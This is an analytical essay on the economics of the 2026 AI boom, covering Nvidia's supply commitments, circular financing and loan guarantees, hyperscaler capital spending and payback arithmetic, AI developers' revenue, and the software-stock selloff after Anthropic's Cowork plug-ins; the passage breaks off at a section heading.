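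If a larger fall in demand had made a fifth of the supply commitments worthless in January, Nvidia would have lost $19 billion, or 43% of the quarter's operating profit. A fifth of October's $390 billion would be $78 billion, slightly more than the latest quarter's entire operating profit. Nvidia could survive either loss, but the second would come on top of the lost sales.

The one-fifth figure is only an illustration. The amount Nvidia could recover would depend on what it had ordered. Most of the $160 billion increase between April and July was for memory. Other companies also need memory, so Nvidia might be able to resell some of it, but a fall in AI spending would probably also lower the price. Nvidia expected $267 billion of July's $279 billion in commitments to fall due by January 2029, about two and a half years later, while its revenue guidance covered three months.

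Nvidia may also have made these commitments to shut out competitors. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed the quarter's jump mainly to memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that such buying keeps rivals from getting enough production capacity. If so, some of the orders are worth placing even when Nvidia is unsure it will need them, so their size is weaker evidence of the demand it expects. The same article mentions a report that Huang, before he left the company in autumn 2026, had begun to doubt that the strategy could last.

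### What customers owed and what was in stock

Struggling customers might pay late. At the end of January, customers owed Nvidia $38.5 billion, or about 51 days of sales (based on revenue of $68.1 billion over the 91-day quarter), compared with 53 days a year earlier. Receivables had grown by two-thirds over the year, but sales had grown even faster.

The same calculation for inventory uses cost of revenue, because companies record inventory at cost. Inventory of $21.4 billion and cost of revenue of $17.0 billion give 114 days, up from 86.

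| End of quarter | Receivables, days of sales | Inventory, days of cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 53 | 86 |
| October 2025 | 53 | 119 |
| January 2026 | 51 | 114 |
| April 2026 | 45 | 115 |
| July 2026 | 60 | 119 |

The January receivables figure is good evidence that customers as a whole were not paying more slowly. But it is an average on a single day, so it could mask a late payer among prompt ones. It also does not show whether customers paid from their own profits or with money Nvidia had invested in them.

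By July the figure had risen to 60 days from 45 in April, so customers owed Nvidia about $16 billion more than they would have at the April figure. Cash from operations fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion between the two quarters, partly because customers paid more slowly and partly because of taxes. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz linked the slower payment to the growing share of sales to buyers that need financing. Nvidia said it had given longer terms on large orders to certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. According to its quarterly report, such customers have 90 days to a year to pay, while payment is normally due shortly after delivery. If that is accurate, the extra credit went to strong companies and not to the small cloud firms that worry critics. Nvidia was still extending credit to its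 own customers, though, and had yet to collect some of the quarter's record revenue.

The rise in Nvidia's inventory is harder to interpret. A growing company needs more stock for the next quarter than it used in the last one, but growth does not account for this rise. Inventory went from about 71 days of the following quarter's costs in January 2025 to 95 days in January 2026, excluding the H20 charge. Nvidia may have been building a larger reserve, or its newer systems may take longer to make. About 41% of the January 2026 inventory was unfinished goods, so that share was not made up of products Nvidia had failed to sell.

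Write-downs would be a clearer warning, because a company has to record a loss on inventory it no longer expects to sell at a profit. Nvidia's write-downs were lower in the January quarter than a year earlier. That is a good sign, although managers decide when to write inventory down and can be slow to admit a problem. From October 2025 to July 2026, Nvidia held between 114 and 119 days of inventory while quarterly revenue rose 69%, which gives little support to the fear of a glut. The growing risk is in its supply commitments, most of which do not appear on the balance sheet.

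### A few large customers

Any of these measures could change quickly because a few companies account for so much of Nvidia's business. Two direct customers provided 22% and 14% of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $78 billion together. Three direct customers owed 56% of receivables in January, or roughly $21.5 billion.

In July five customers each owed at least 10% of the money due to Nvidia, and together they owed 70%. The share owed by the largest three had fallen to 49%, and two others had crossed Nvidia's 10% reporting threshold, so concentration had not necessarily worsened. Some direct customers assemble servers for other companies, so the list does not show exactly whose spending Nvidia depends on.

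In the July quarter, hyperscale customers, a category in which Nvidia includes more than the four companies called hyperscalers here, made up 55% of its data center revenue. The rest came from specialist AI clouds, other businesses and governments, and it grew 25% in the quarter while hyperscale sales grew 13%. Nvidia's dependence on hyperscalers was probably falling by less than these figures suggest, because the company noted that hyperscalers were renting from AI clouds, so part of the faster-growing group relied on the same budgets. Nvidia was also helping to finance the growth of many of the other AI clouds.

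### How circular financing works

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees customers who then buy its products. In a simplified case, the money moves like this:

1. Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. It records the shares as an asset, so its profit does not change.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on computing power from a cloud company.
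3. The cloud company spends the $10 billion on Nvidia systems.
4. Nvidia books $10 billion of revenue. The systems cost it $2.5 billion to make, so its gross profit rises by $7.5 billion.

Nvidia now has its cash back, less the $2.5 billion, and still owns the shares. If the developer succeeds, Nvidia has made both a sale and a good investment. If the developer fails, Nvidia writes off its $10 billion investment, which cancels the earlier profit and leaves it $2.5 billion worse off.

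The larger danger is to people who buy Nvidia's shares before the customer runs out of money. After tax at 18%, the $7.5 billion is about $6.2 billion of profit. Investors who expect that profit every year, and who pay 24.5 times earnings as they did in February, would value it at about $150 billion. They would lose that amount when the customer ran out of money, though Nvidia had spent only $2.5 billion making the systems.

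Actual deals are looser than this. In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia systems. Even if Nvidia invested the full $10 billion and Anthropic spent all of it on that contract, Nvidia's money would cover only a third of the cost. Microsoft would also have to pay for buildings and electricity, so only part of the $30 billion would reach Nvidia.

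The sums announced for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, were much larger. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion, in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Fortune's article, citing the data firm PitchBook, also reports a $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI in October. Nvidia probably had not paid that much by then. Its accounts show that it spent $17.5 billion on stakes in private companies in fiscal 2026, $12.8 billion of it in the final quarter, which leaves $4.7 billion for all such purchases in the nine months to 26 October. The $6.6 billion may be the total for a funding round in which Nvidia was one of several investors.

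Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. In January 2026 it announced that it was buying $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. It had agreed the previous September to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The September agreement helps CoreWeave borrow money, which it can use to buy more Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia may never have to pay anything if other customers take the capacity.

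### The money actually paid

In the quarter to January, Nvidia spent $12.8 billion on private stakes, $13.0 billion on the deal with Groq and $3.8 billion on buying back its own shares. The Groq deal was not circular financing, since Nvidia was licensing Groq's technology and not funding a buyer. Circular financing therefore came to at most $12.8 billion. Nvidia's cash flow statement does not show how much of that went to customers and how much to other companies.

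Nvidia also booked $5.5 billion of gains on shares it owned, about 11% of its profit before tax. Most of these were paper gains, and the adjusted profit that beat the forecast did not include any of the $5.5 billion.

Defenders reply that the sums are small beside revenue, and for fiscal 2026 as a whole they were. The $17.5 billion was 8% of the year's revenue. If all of it had come directly back as orders, and Nvidia had lost those orders, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 65%. The proportion was larger in the final quarter, when the $12.8 billion was 19% of revenue, and removing it would have cut growth from 73% to 41%.

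Both calculations overstate how much Nvidia's investments added to its sales, because much of the money went elsewhere or had not been spent. They may also miss some of the effect, because a young company with a famous shareholder can borrow several dollars for each dollar it receives in equity. Nobody can work out from Nvidia's accounts how much those companies would have bought without its help.

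The sums then grew faster than revenue. In the six months to July 2026 Nvidia spent $42.4 billion, or 24% of its revenue, on shares in public and private companies, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Gains on shares reached $15.9 billion in the April quarter, or 23% of profit before tax. The reply that the investments are small was fair in February but much weaker by the summer. By November the securities regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026).

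### From stakes to guarantees

During 2026 Nvidia expanded its guarantees, which cost it nothing unless a customer defaults. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia's guarantees for other cloud companies had been about $3.5 billion since January.

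If OpenAI defaults on a lease there, Nvidia may have to pay part of what OpenAI owes. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the buildings are completed, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Kress said in November that financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must be under way before the guarantee applies, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The most Nvidia could have to pay under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion by then, and it had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

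Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment on the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, that is $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, enough to cover the whole guarantee. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and Nvidia's sales to other customers would probably be falling then too.

Nvidia promises to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies if they cannot find other tenants, and may receive a share of their rental income if they do. It had $36 billion of these agreements in July. "We're not making loans," Kress told analysts in August, according to Fortune (2026), adding that independent lenders still judged each deal on its merits. That is accurate, but Nvidia has already taken on some of the risk in the deals these lenders judge. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the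 Line for Neoclouds* described the company as something of a central bank for these firms.

In July, after reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI, the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial told clients. The price was still low, so investors considered a default unlikely, but about twice as likely as before.

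### The telecoms precedent

Equipment makers did something similar in the telecoms boom of about 2000. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment, a practice called vendor financing. When investors stopped funding the new companies, many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and future orders. Lucent alone had promised about $8 billion in vendor financing, nearly a quarter of its annual revenue.

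In February 2026 Nvidia was well below that level. Its investments in private companies for the year and its guarantees together equalled about 10% of revenue, and some of those investments were not in customers. By October the most it could owe under its guarantees alone was about a third of its revenue over the previous four quarters. Lucent's and Nvidia's ratios are not strictly comparable, because Lucent's borrowers could draw their loans within a few years, while Nvidia's guarantees cover rent over two decades.

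Nvidia is also much richer than Lucent was. It generated $74.4 billion of cash from operations in the first half of fiscal 2027 and held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July, against debt of $33.4 billion. Its customers seem to be using what they buy, whereas much of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom went unused for years. In *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*, Morningstar cited high rental prices for GPUs as a sign that computing power was still scarce, and approved of Nvidia's reasons for its commitments. Rental prices should have fallen if customers were buying chips only to keep money circulating and leaving them idle.

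High rental prices are good evidence against fake demand, but they do not show that the demand will last. AI developers rent many of the chips with money from investors, and a shortage could end if investors stopped funding them. To bring in more outside money, Nvidia announced plans in August with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. If those investors bear the losses, Nvidia will be less exposed than Lucent was, though it would still lose the orders.

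## The spending plans of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon

Whether Nvidia profits from its orders with suppliers depends largely on the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon). In late January and early February 2026, investors learned that these four companies would spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. Their shares fell before Nvidia's, weeks ahead of its earnings report.

### Four budgets in two weeks

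Microsoft and Meta published their results on 28 January, and Alphabet and Amazon followed in early February. The spending plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the share price moves come from *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026), a Bloomberg report of 15 February. Amazon's 2025 figure comes from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The other 2025 figures are rounded sums of the companies' quarterly totals.

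| | Spent in 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Shares by mid-February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $118 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | down over 16% since 28 January |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $115–135 billion | rose after its results, then fell 13% |
| Alphabet | about $91 billion | $175–185 billion | down 11% from a recent peak |
| Amazon | $128 billion | $200 billion | down over 16% since 28 January |

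Bloomberg put the four companies' planned spending for 2026 above $600 billion, and Fitzgerald put it above $640 billion. Either figure is about 50% more than in 2025. The totals differ partly because Microsoft, whose financial year starts in July, had given no plan for calendar 2026.

Bloomberg attributed most of the falls to investors losing patience with spending that had not yet brought in matching revenue. Amazon, which planned to spend 56% more than in 2025, had its longest losing streak in about 20 years. Alphabet fell even though many investors considered it the group's biggest winner from AI. Anthony Saglimbene, a strategist at Ameriprise, said shareholders had been content to wait for the payoff but now wanted to know when it would come.

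Meta's shares rose at first because strong revenue growth outweighed a higher-than-expected budget. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) offers another reason. Of the five companies it counted as hyperscalers, only Meta had increased its trailing twelve-month free cash flow from the previous quarter.

The combined loss of market value was nearly $1.5 trillion, almost six times what Nvidia lost on 26 February. But Bloomberg measured Alphabet's fall from a recent peak and Meta's from the top of its rally, so part of the loss probably only erased gains made days earlier.

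### Cash, borrowing and depreciation

On 10 February the Swiss bank UBS downgraded technology shares from attractive to neutral. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, an investment chief there, told clients that capital expenditure would take almost 100% of the hyperscalers' cash from operations, against a ten-year average of 40%. If $600 billion of spending was almost all of that cash, 40% would have been about $240 billion, leaving about $360 billion for dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions and savings.

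A company that spends all its operating cash on data centers needs outside money for anything else, and Hoffmann-Burchardi noted that companies were already funding more of the spending with debt and new shares. Like debt, leases commit a company to future payments. Gerut reported that the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. If AI earns less than expected, profits suffer even at a company that paid cash, but one that borrowed or signed leases also has to keep paying its lenders and landlords.

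This spending reduces profits later, through a yearly deduction called depreciation. Alphabet told analysts in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The rest went on data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. If Alphabet spent $200 billion, split the same way, and its data centers lasted 20 years on average, it would deduct about $25 billion a year.

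That delay can make a company look very profitable while it spends more cash than it takes in. Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the quarter to September 2026, the highest in its history. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to the same date was minus $42.4 billion.

### What $100 billion of data centers must earn

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the companies need. Take $100 billion of data centers with Alphabet's mix, $65 billion of chips and other equipment and $35 billion of buildings. Assume that:

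- the equipment lasts six years and the buildings 20;
- running costs, including electricity, staff, software development and sales, are $10 billion a year;
- the owner wants 35% of revenue as operating profit, slightly less than Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses earned in autumn 2026.

The owner then needs revenue of

(65 ÷ 6 + 35 ÷ 20 + 10) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $34.7 billion a year.

The $10 billion is the least certain of these numbers. Each extra billion of running costs adds about $1.5 billion to the revenue needed.

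| Equipment lasts | Depreciation a year | All costs | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $12.6 billion | $22.6 billion | $34.7 billion |
| 4 years | $18.0 billion | $28.0 billion | $43.1 billion |
| 3 years | $23.4 billion | $33.4 billion | $51.4 billion |

Cutting the life of the equipment from six years to three raises the revenue needed by 48%, rather than doubling it, because the buildings and the running costs stay the same. Part of the increase comes from holding profit at a fixed percentage of revenue. An owner who accepted the same profit in dollars, about $12.2 billion a year, would need $45.6 billion in revenue.

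Microsoft spends a larger share of its capital expenditure on short-lived equipment. Such assets made up about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion it spent in the quarter to September, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. With that mix, $100 billion of spending would have to bring in $36.5 billion a year if the short-lived equipment lasted six years and $55.8 billion if it lasted three.

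Chips can work for six years but earn little in the last few, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If a company writes off equipment over six years and it becomes worthless after three, the company will have overstated its profits by $10.8 billion a year for every $100 billion invested, and will then have to take a loss of $32.5 billion. But customers will keep renting old chips while capacity is scarce, so whether three years or six is the better assumption depends partly on how long the shortage lasts.

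### Huang's reply, the backlogs and the shortages

On the February call, Huang told Arya that the cloud companies' spending would pay for itself. He said AI agents had become useful to businesses, which had created enormous demand for computing. "Compute is revenues," he said. AI models produce their output in tokens, small pieces of text that cloud companies charge for, so revenue cannot grow without the computing power to produce them.

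Huang had a financial interest in this spending because Nvidia sells the chips. His argument also shows only that cloud companies need capacity to earn AI revenue. They could still lose money if they sold every token at too low a price.

Evidence on token prices is mixed. Amazon's service for running AI models, Bedrock, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, while the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest revenue grew much more slowly than use, perhaps because the price of a token fell by more than half. But Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said tokens from high-quality models had sold for more than the company expected.

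Hood also gave the best evidence for Huang's view. Microsoft's engineers had found ways to get more work out of the chips and storage it already owned, and the company offered the freed capacity to AI customers. Azure, its cloud platform, grew 48% that quarter, above the 44.8% analysts had expected. Some outside capacity had arrived late, so new data centers don't fully explain the faster growth. This is close to what Huang described, with extra capacity turning into revenue almost at once.

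Other reports of shortages point the same way:

- In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, although market analysts could not yet connect the spending to appreciable returns.
- In April, Hood expected Microsoft to remain short of capacity through 2026, according to Fortune (2026).
- In October, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast.

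All of this comes from companies that want to justify their budgets, but fast-growing cloud revenue supports it.

The cloud companies also point to their order backlogs, the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Amazon's cloud backlog was $200 billion in September 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), and $578 billion a year later, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial backlog, which includes more than cloud computing, rose 73% to $677 billion.

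These backlogs are contracts, so they are better evidence than a manager's forecast, but their value depends on who signed them, because a customer that runs out of money may not pay even under a binding contract. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's stock market prospectus that Anthropic alone had agreed to $630 billion of computing contracts with several suppliers by October, 70% of which was non-cancellable. Backlogs also grow unevenly. The value of Microsoft's new commercial orders fell 12% from a year earlier in the September quarter, because the earlier quarter had included one very large Azure order.

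### The budgets since February

Anyone who expected the hyperscalers to cut their budgets during 2026 was wrong. Fitzgerald gives these plans for the year:

| | January–February | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
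| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because of the late deliveries, which Hood did not link to weaker demand. In April, Fortune reported a higher Microsoft figure of $190 billion for "this year", which may refer to the financial year that began in July. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attributed about $25 billion of it to more expensive components. That $25 billion buys no extra computing power, so spending grows faster than capacity, and the cloud companies have to earn back the extra spending.

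Together the four companies spent over $210 billion in the September quarter, 84% more than a year before. By October they had also begun to answer Arya's question about 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) put Alphabet's expected spending for 2027 at $300 billion. Fitzgerald thought a combined $1 trillion was likely. According to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected spending on all technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

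### Cash after the autumn results

UBS's warning about cash has held up well. In the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Their capital expenditure was more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and, assuming they spent no less in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, at least about $114 billion in that quarter. Adding the $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash flow of roughly $690 billion, of which about 91% went on capital expenditure. The estimate is a little rough because the spending totals include some leased equipment.

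The companies varied widely around the average. Amazon generated $168.3 billion of operating cash and spent about $210.7 billion, or 125% of it, on property and equipment after incentives and resales, up from 89% a year earlier. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026) put Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow at $1.2 billion in the spring, so most of the deterioration came in six months. In the September quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, though a European fine and stocks of AI chips for sale also reduced Alphabet's. Only Microsoft's was still positive, and Hood expected it to remain so for the financial year to June 2027. According to Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026), AI spending at five technology companies had overtaken their operating cash.

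Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. By September it had also committed to pay $924 billion for future purchases and $152 billion for leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these commitments come to $1.08 trillion, or about two years of Alphabet's revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same total and reports that some of the commitments run past 2031.

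Meta found partners for data centers in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion. It is to provide 20% of the money, about $8.2 billion, and rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. This replaces most of Meta's upfront construction spending with later rent, so its free cash flow may look better than its future rent commitments would suggest.

Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would stretch the group further. If the group's operating cash flow grew 29% a year, as Amazon's just had, it would rise from $690 billion to about $950 billion in calendar 2027. The companies would still have to raise another $50 billion, even if they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. Companies of this size could probably borrow that easily. Borrowing would be harder if cash flow grew at half that rate, because the gap would be closer to $180 billion.

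Investors responded to the autumn reports much as they had in February. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October and Amazon's dropped 7% the next day, although cloud revenue was growing faster at both companies. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% after it spent less than analysts had predicted. Meta's shares gained over 5% in the first hours after its results, but Herrera wrote a week later that they had fallen because of its budget and negative cash flow.

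Alphabet's search revenue had grown 12% when analysts expected 15%, and Amazon had given a cautious forecast for holiday sales, so it is not clear that investors now cared more about cash than about cloud growth. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for building with shareholders' money. He called this a "how do we pay for it" problem and saw no lack of demand.

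### Cloud revenue against the payback

The cloud results support Lango's view of demand. Azure's growth rose from 40% in the first quarter of 2026 to 43% in the second and 48% in the third. Growth at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose from 28% to 37% and then 39% over the same quarters. The Google figures in the table come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

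| July–September 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39% | about 35% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | not published | not published |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36% | about 24% |

Both published margins widened while depreciation grew, which is good news for the companies. But chips bought in the autumn had hardly begun to affect these figures, so the margins may narrow later.

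The three cloud businesses were together taking in revenue at an annual rate about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet spent about $337 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. By the payback calculation above, that spending needs to bring in $117 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years and $173 billion if it lasts three. The new cloud revenue was enough if the equipment lasts about three and a half years or longer.

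This comparison is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Some of the $337 billion replaced old servers or paid for Amazon's warehouses and Google's search engine, which don't have to produce new cloud revenue. The calculation also attributes all the growth in cloud revenue to AI data centers, including ordinary storage and computing that customers would have bought anyway. The comparison at least suggests that the 2025 spending was not obviously wasted. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) had reached a similar view in July in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, seeing the first returns appear as free cash flow shrank.

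The 2026 budgets would require more revenue. The same three companies planned to spend about $590 billion, which would need $205 billion of yearly revenue if the equipment lasts six years and $303 billion if it lasts three. If AWS grows 40% in the next year, as Jassy predicts, and Azure and Google Cloud keep growing at their present rates, the three will add about $264 billion. Nearly half of that would come from Google Cloud doubling again, which would be hard for a business already earning more than $120 billion a year.

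Meta is harder to judge because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its revenue rose 26% in the September quarter, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from AI. Meta said its new AI model, Muse, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could then become profitable if its revenue grew as planned.

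### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The cloud companies get much of their AI revenue from other AI companies, so they will recover their spending in the long run only if those AI companies find enough customers of their own.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. In the last quarter of 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in about $2.08 per dollar, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. It reported a loss of $80 billion for the half year, nearly all of it from a change in the value of convertible notes. Excluding that change and other items such as staff shares, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Free cash flow was about $3.5 billion.

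This is the strongest evidence against the simplest form of the spending doubt, that nobody will pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips. Whether Anthropic can afford its own commitments is still uncertain. The non-cancellable part of its contracts, about $441 billion, was nearly ten times its annualised second-quarter revenue. Some of those payments are due as late as 2033, and the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it raised another $81 billion on the stock market in November, but it still has to grow several times larger to pay comfortably.

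OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) attributes these figures to sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. The sources blamed the slowdown on a disappointing reception for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model and customers who were not increasing their spending. That rate equals $12.5 billion a quarter, less than OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in its latest quarter, so investors were in effect covering about half of its costs. OpenAI was also reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

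Two months of flat revenue could be a pause. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. It also stressed both businesses to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic, which would matter a great deal to OpenAI's lenders but much less to a cloud company that serves both. Still, the episode is a problem for Huang's argument, because OpenAI's revenue stopped growing even though it is one of the largest users of computing power in the world.

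### How many businesses use AI, and how many profit

Surveys suggest slower change than the cloud results do. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising only gradually. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

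A company can answer yes to McKinsey's question even if the effect is tiny, which makes the lack of any increase more discouraging for the cloud companies. But the share of companies answering yes doesn't measure the effect in dollars, so it can stay flat while the companies that already benefit gain much more.

Sales figures suggest that heavy users account for much of the growth. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Microsoft had 30 million paid seats for its Copilot assistant by the summer, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. The number of customers using credits under its pay-by-use plan grew more than 75% in the next quarter. These customers probably find AI worth the money, or at least expect to. But many may still be experimenting, and a company that has seen no effect on its profits by the time its contract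 ends could easily decide not to renew.

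## The fall in software shares after Anthropic's new tools

Anthropic's fast-growing sales suggest that AI can earn back some of the money spent on data centers. But businesses may pay for Anthropic's products partly by spending less on other companies' software. Investors' fear of this had pushed down shares in legal publishers since the summer of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. In February 2026 the fear spread to shares across the software industry, as Anthropic announced new products and uses for its Claude models.

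### The plug-ins of 30 January

In mid-January Anthropic launched Claude Cowork. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a general-purpose agent that reads, changes and creates files on a user's computer. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plug-ins that adapt Cowork to particular jobs.

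Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists 11 plug-ins, all free to copy and change, for work such as sales, finance, marketing, customer support and law. Each is a set of files containing instructions, shortcut commands and connections to a company's data. In Anthropic's example, a sales plug-in could connect Claude to a company's customer records and teach it how the company sells. Staff could then ask Claude to research a prospect or follow up on a call.

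The legal plug-in is for companies' in-house lawyers. One command checks a contract clause by clause against positions the company has set, marks problems green, yellow or red, and suggests new wording. Another sorts confidentiality agreements into those ready for standard approval and those a lawyer should read. Others check agreements with suppliers, prepare briefings and draft replies to routine requests. Anthropic's *Legal*, the page that describes the plug-in, tells users to have licensed attorneys review everything the plug-in produces.

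The release was modest. Anthropic called it a research preview, and companies could not yet easily share plug-ins among their staff. The legal plug-in also lacked a library of cases and statutes, which is the main thing lawyers get from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database.

### The falls of 3 February

Heavy selling began on Tuesday 3 February, the second trading day after the announcement. RELX, which owns the LexisNexis legal database, and its Dutch competitor Wolters Kluwer fell first, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

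| | Main business | Shares on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | online legal documents | −19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | legal and tax information, news | −16% |
| RELX | legal and scientific information | −14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | legal, tax and medical information | about −13% |
| Omnicom | advertising | −11.2% |
| FactSet | financial data | −10.5% |
| DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe | business and design software | −7% to −11% |
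| Microsoft | software and cloud computing | −2.9% |

The Thomson Reuters figure comes from Morningstar, the range for DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe from Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, and the other figures from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Reuters reported that shares in its parent, Thomson Reuters, were down almost 18% during trading and heading for their worst day on record. RELX was heading for its biggest one-day fall since 1988 and had lost nearly half its value in a year. On Wednesday the selling spread to software companies in India, Japan and China, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*.

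The plug-ins do not explain every fall that day. The French advertising group Publicis lost over 9% after publishing its results, and Nvidia lost 2.8%, although a better Claude should be good for Nvidia's sales. But four of the largest falls were at companies with big legal businesses, which is consistent with the legal plug-in being the trigger. Mike Archibald, a fund manager at AGF Investments, told Reuters that investors sometimes sell before they have examined the news.

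By 26 February the main fund of American software shares, run by iShares, was down 22.6% for the year. It would have to rise 29% to recover that loss.

### How agents could take software companies' revenue

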